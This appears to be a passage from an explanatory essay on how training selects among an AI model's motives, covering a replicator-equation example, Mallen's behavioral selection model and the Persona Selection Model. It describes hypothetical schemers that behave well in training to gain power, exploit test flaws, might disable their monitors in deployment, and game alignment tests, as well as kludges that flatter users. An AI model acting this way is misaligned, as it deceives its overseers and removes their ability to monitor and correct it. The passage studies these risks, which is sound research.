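| Share of attempts at the start | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Eventual share, replicator equation | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Eventual share, ordinary gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two successful motives earn the same reward and have the same advantage, so the one that starts out more common stays ahead. If the desire for reward had started out more common, it would have stayed ahead instead. The outcome depends on the starting shares and the type of gradient.

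A real model does not draw its motives separately in this way, and several may affect one response. Two networks can also give identical answers with identical rewards and still receive different updates, because the score function depends on their parameters. Training may therefore favour one motive over another, but the covariance between reward and behaviour would not reveal which. Selection among whole models has the same limitation. If a laboratory keeps the models that score highest on its tests, two models with the same scores are equally fit, whatever their motives.

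Mallen's behavioural selection model, published in 2025, turns this problem into a way of reasoning about AI motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that it is used to consider which patterns of thought would lead an AI to behave during training in ways that help those patterns survive into deployment, when people use the finished system. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward or continued influence for its own sake. A "schemer" wants long-term power for some other purpose and behaves well in training to get it. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as flattering the user.

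If each is perfectly adapted to training, all three behave the same way there, including exploiting a flaw in the tests when that raises their reward. They could behave very differently in deployment. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy far outside its training. Evidence that a model cheats on tests therefore doesn't show how dangerous it is.

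Mallen notes that the model omits some potentially important influences. An AI system's motives might change mainly because it reflects on them. Cultural evolution explains much of human motivation, and Mallen expects something similar among AI systems once they can remember and communicate over long periods. Neither process necessarily favors the motives that covaried with reward during training.

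Choosing between such hypotheses requires evidence about trained models, which should outweigh any analogy with evolution where the two conflict. For example, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. The supporting evidence comes from studies of how models behave, how their training generalises and how they work internally. If the proposal is right, the mix of characters learned in pretraining could help determine which motive a model ends up with when several earn the same reward. The earlier experiment with the characters Alice and Bob shows that such selection is possible, although its designers built those characters in.

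Behavioural tests can also put motives in conflict. Turner's definition suggests a test in which a model must choose between completing a task and receiving the reward for it. But a schemer that recognised the test would choose whatever it expected its developers to prefer. *From personas to intentions* warns that training can improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motives, and calls for new methods that can distinguish between competing explanations of the same behaviour.
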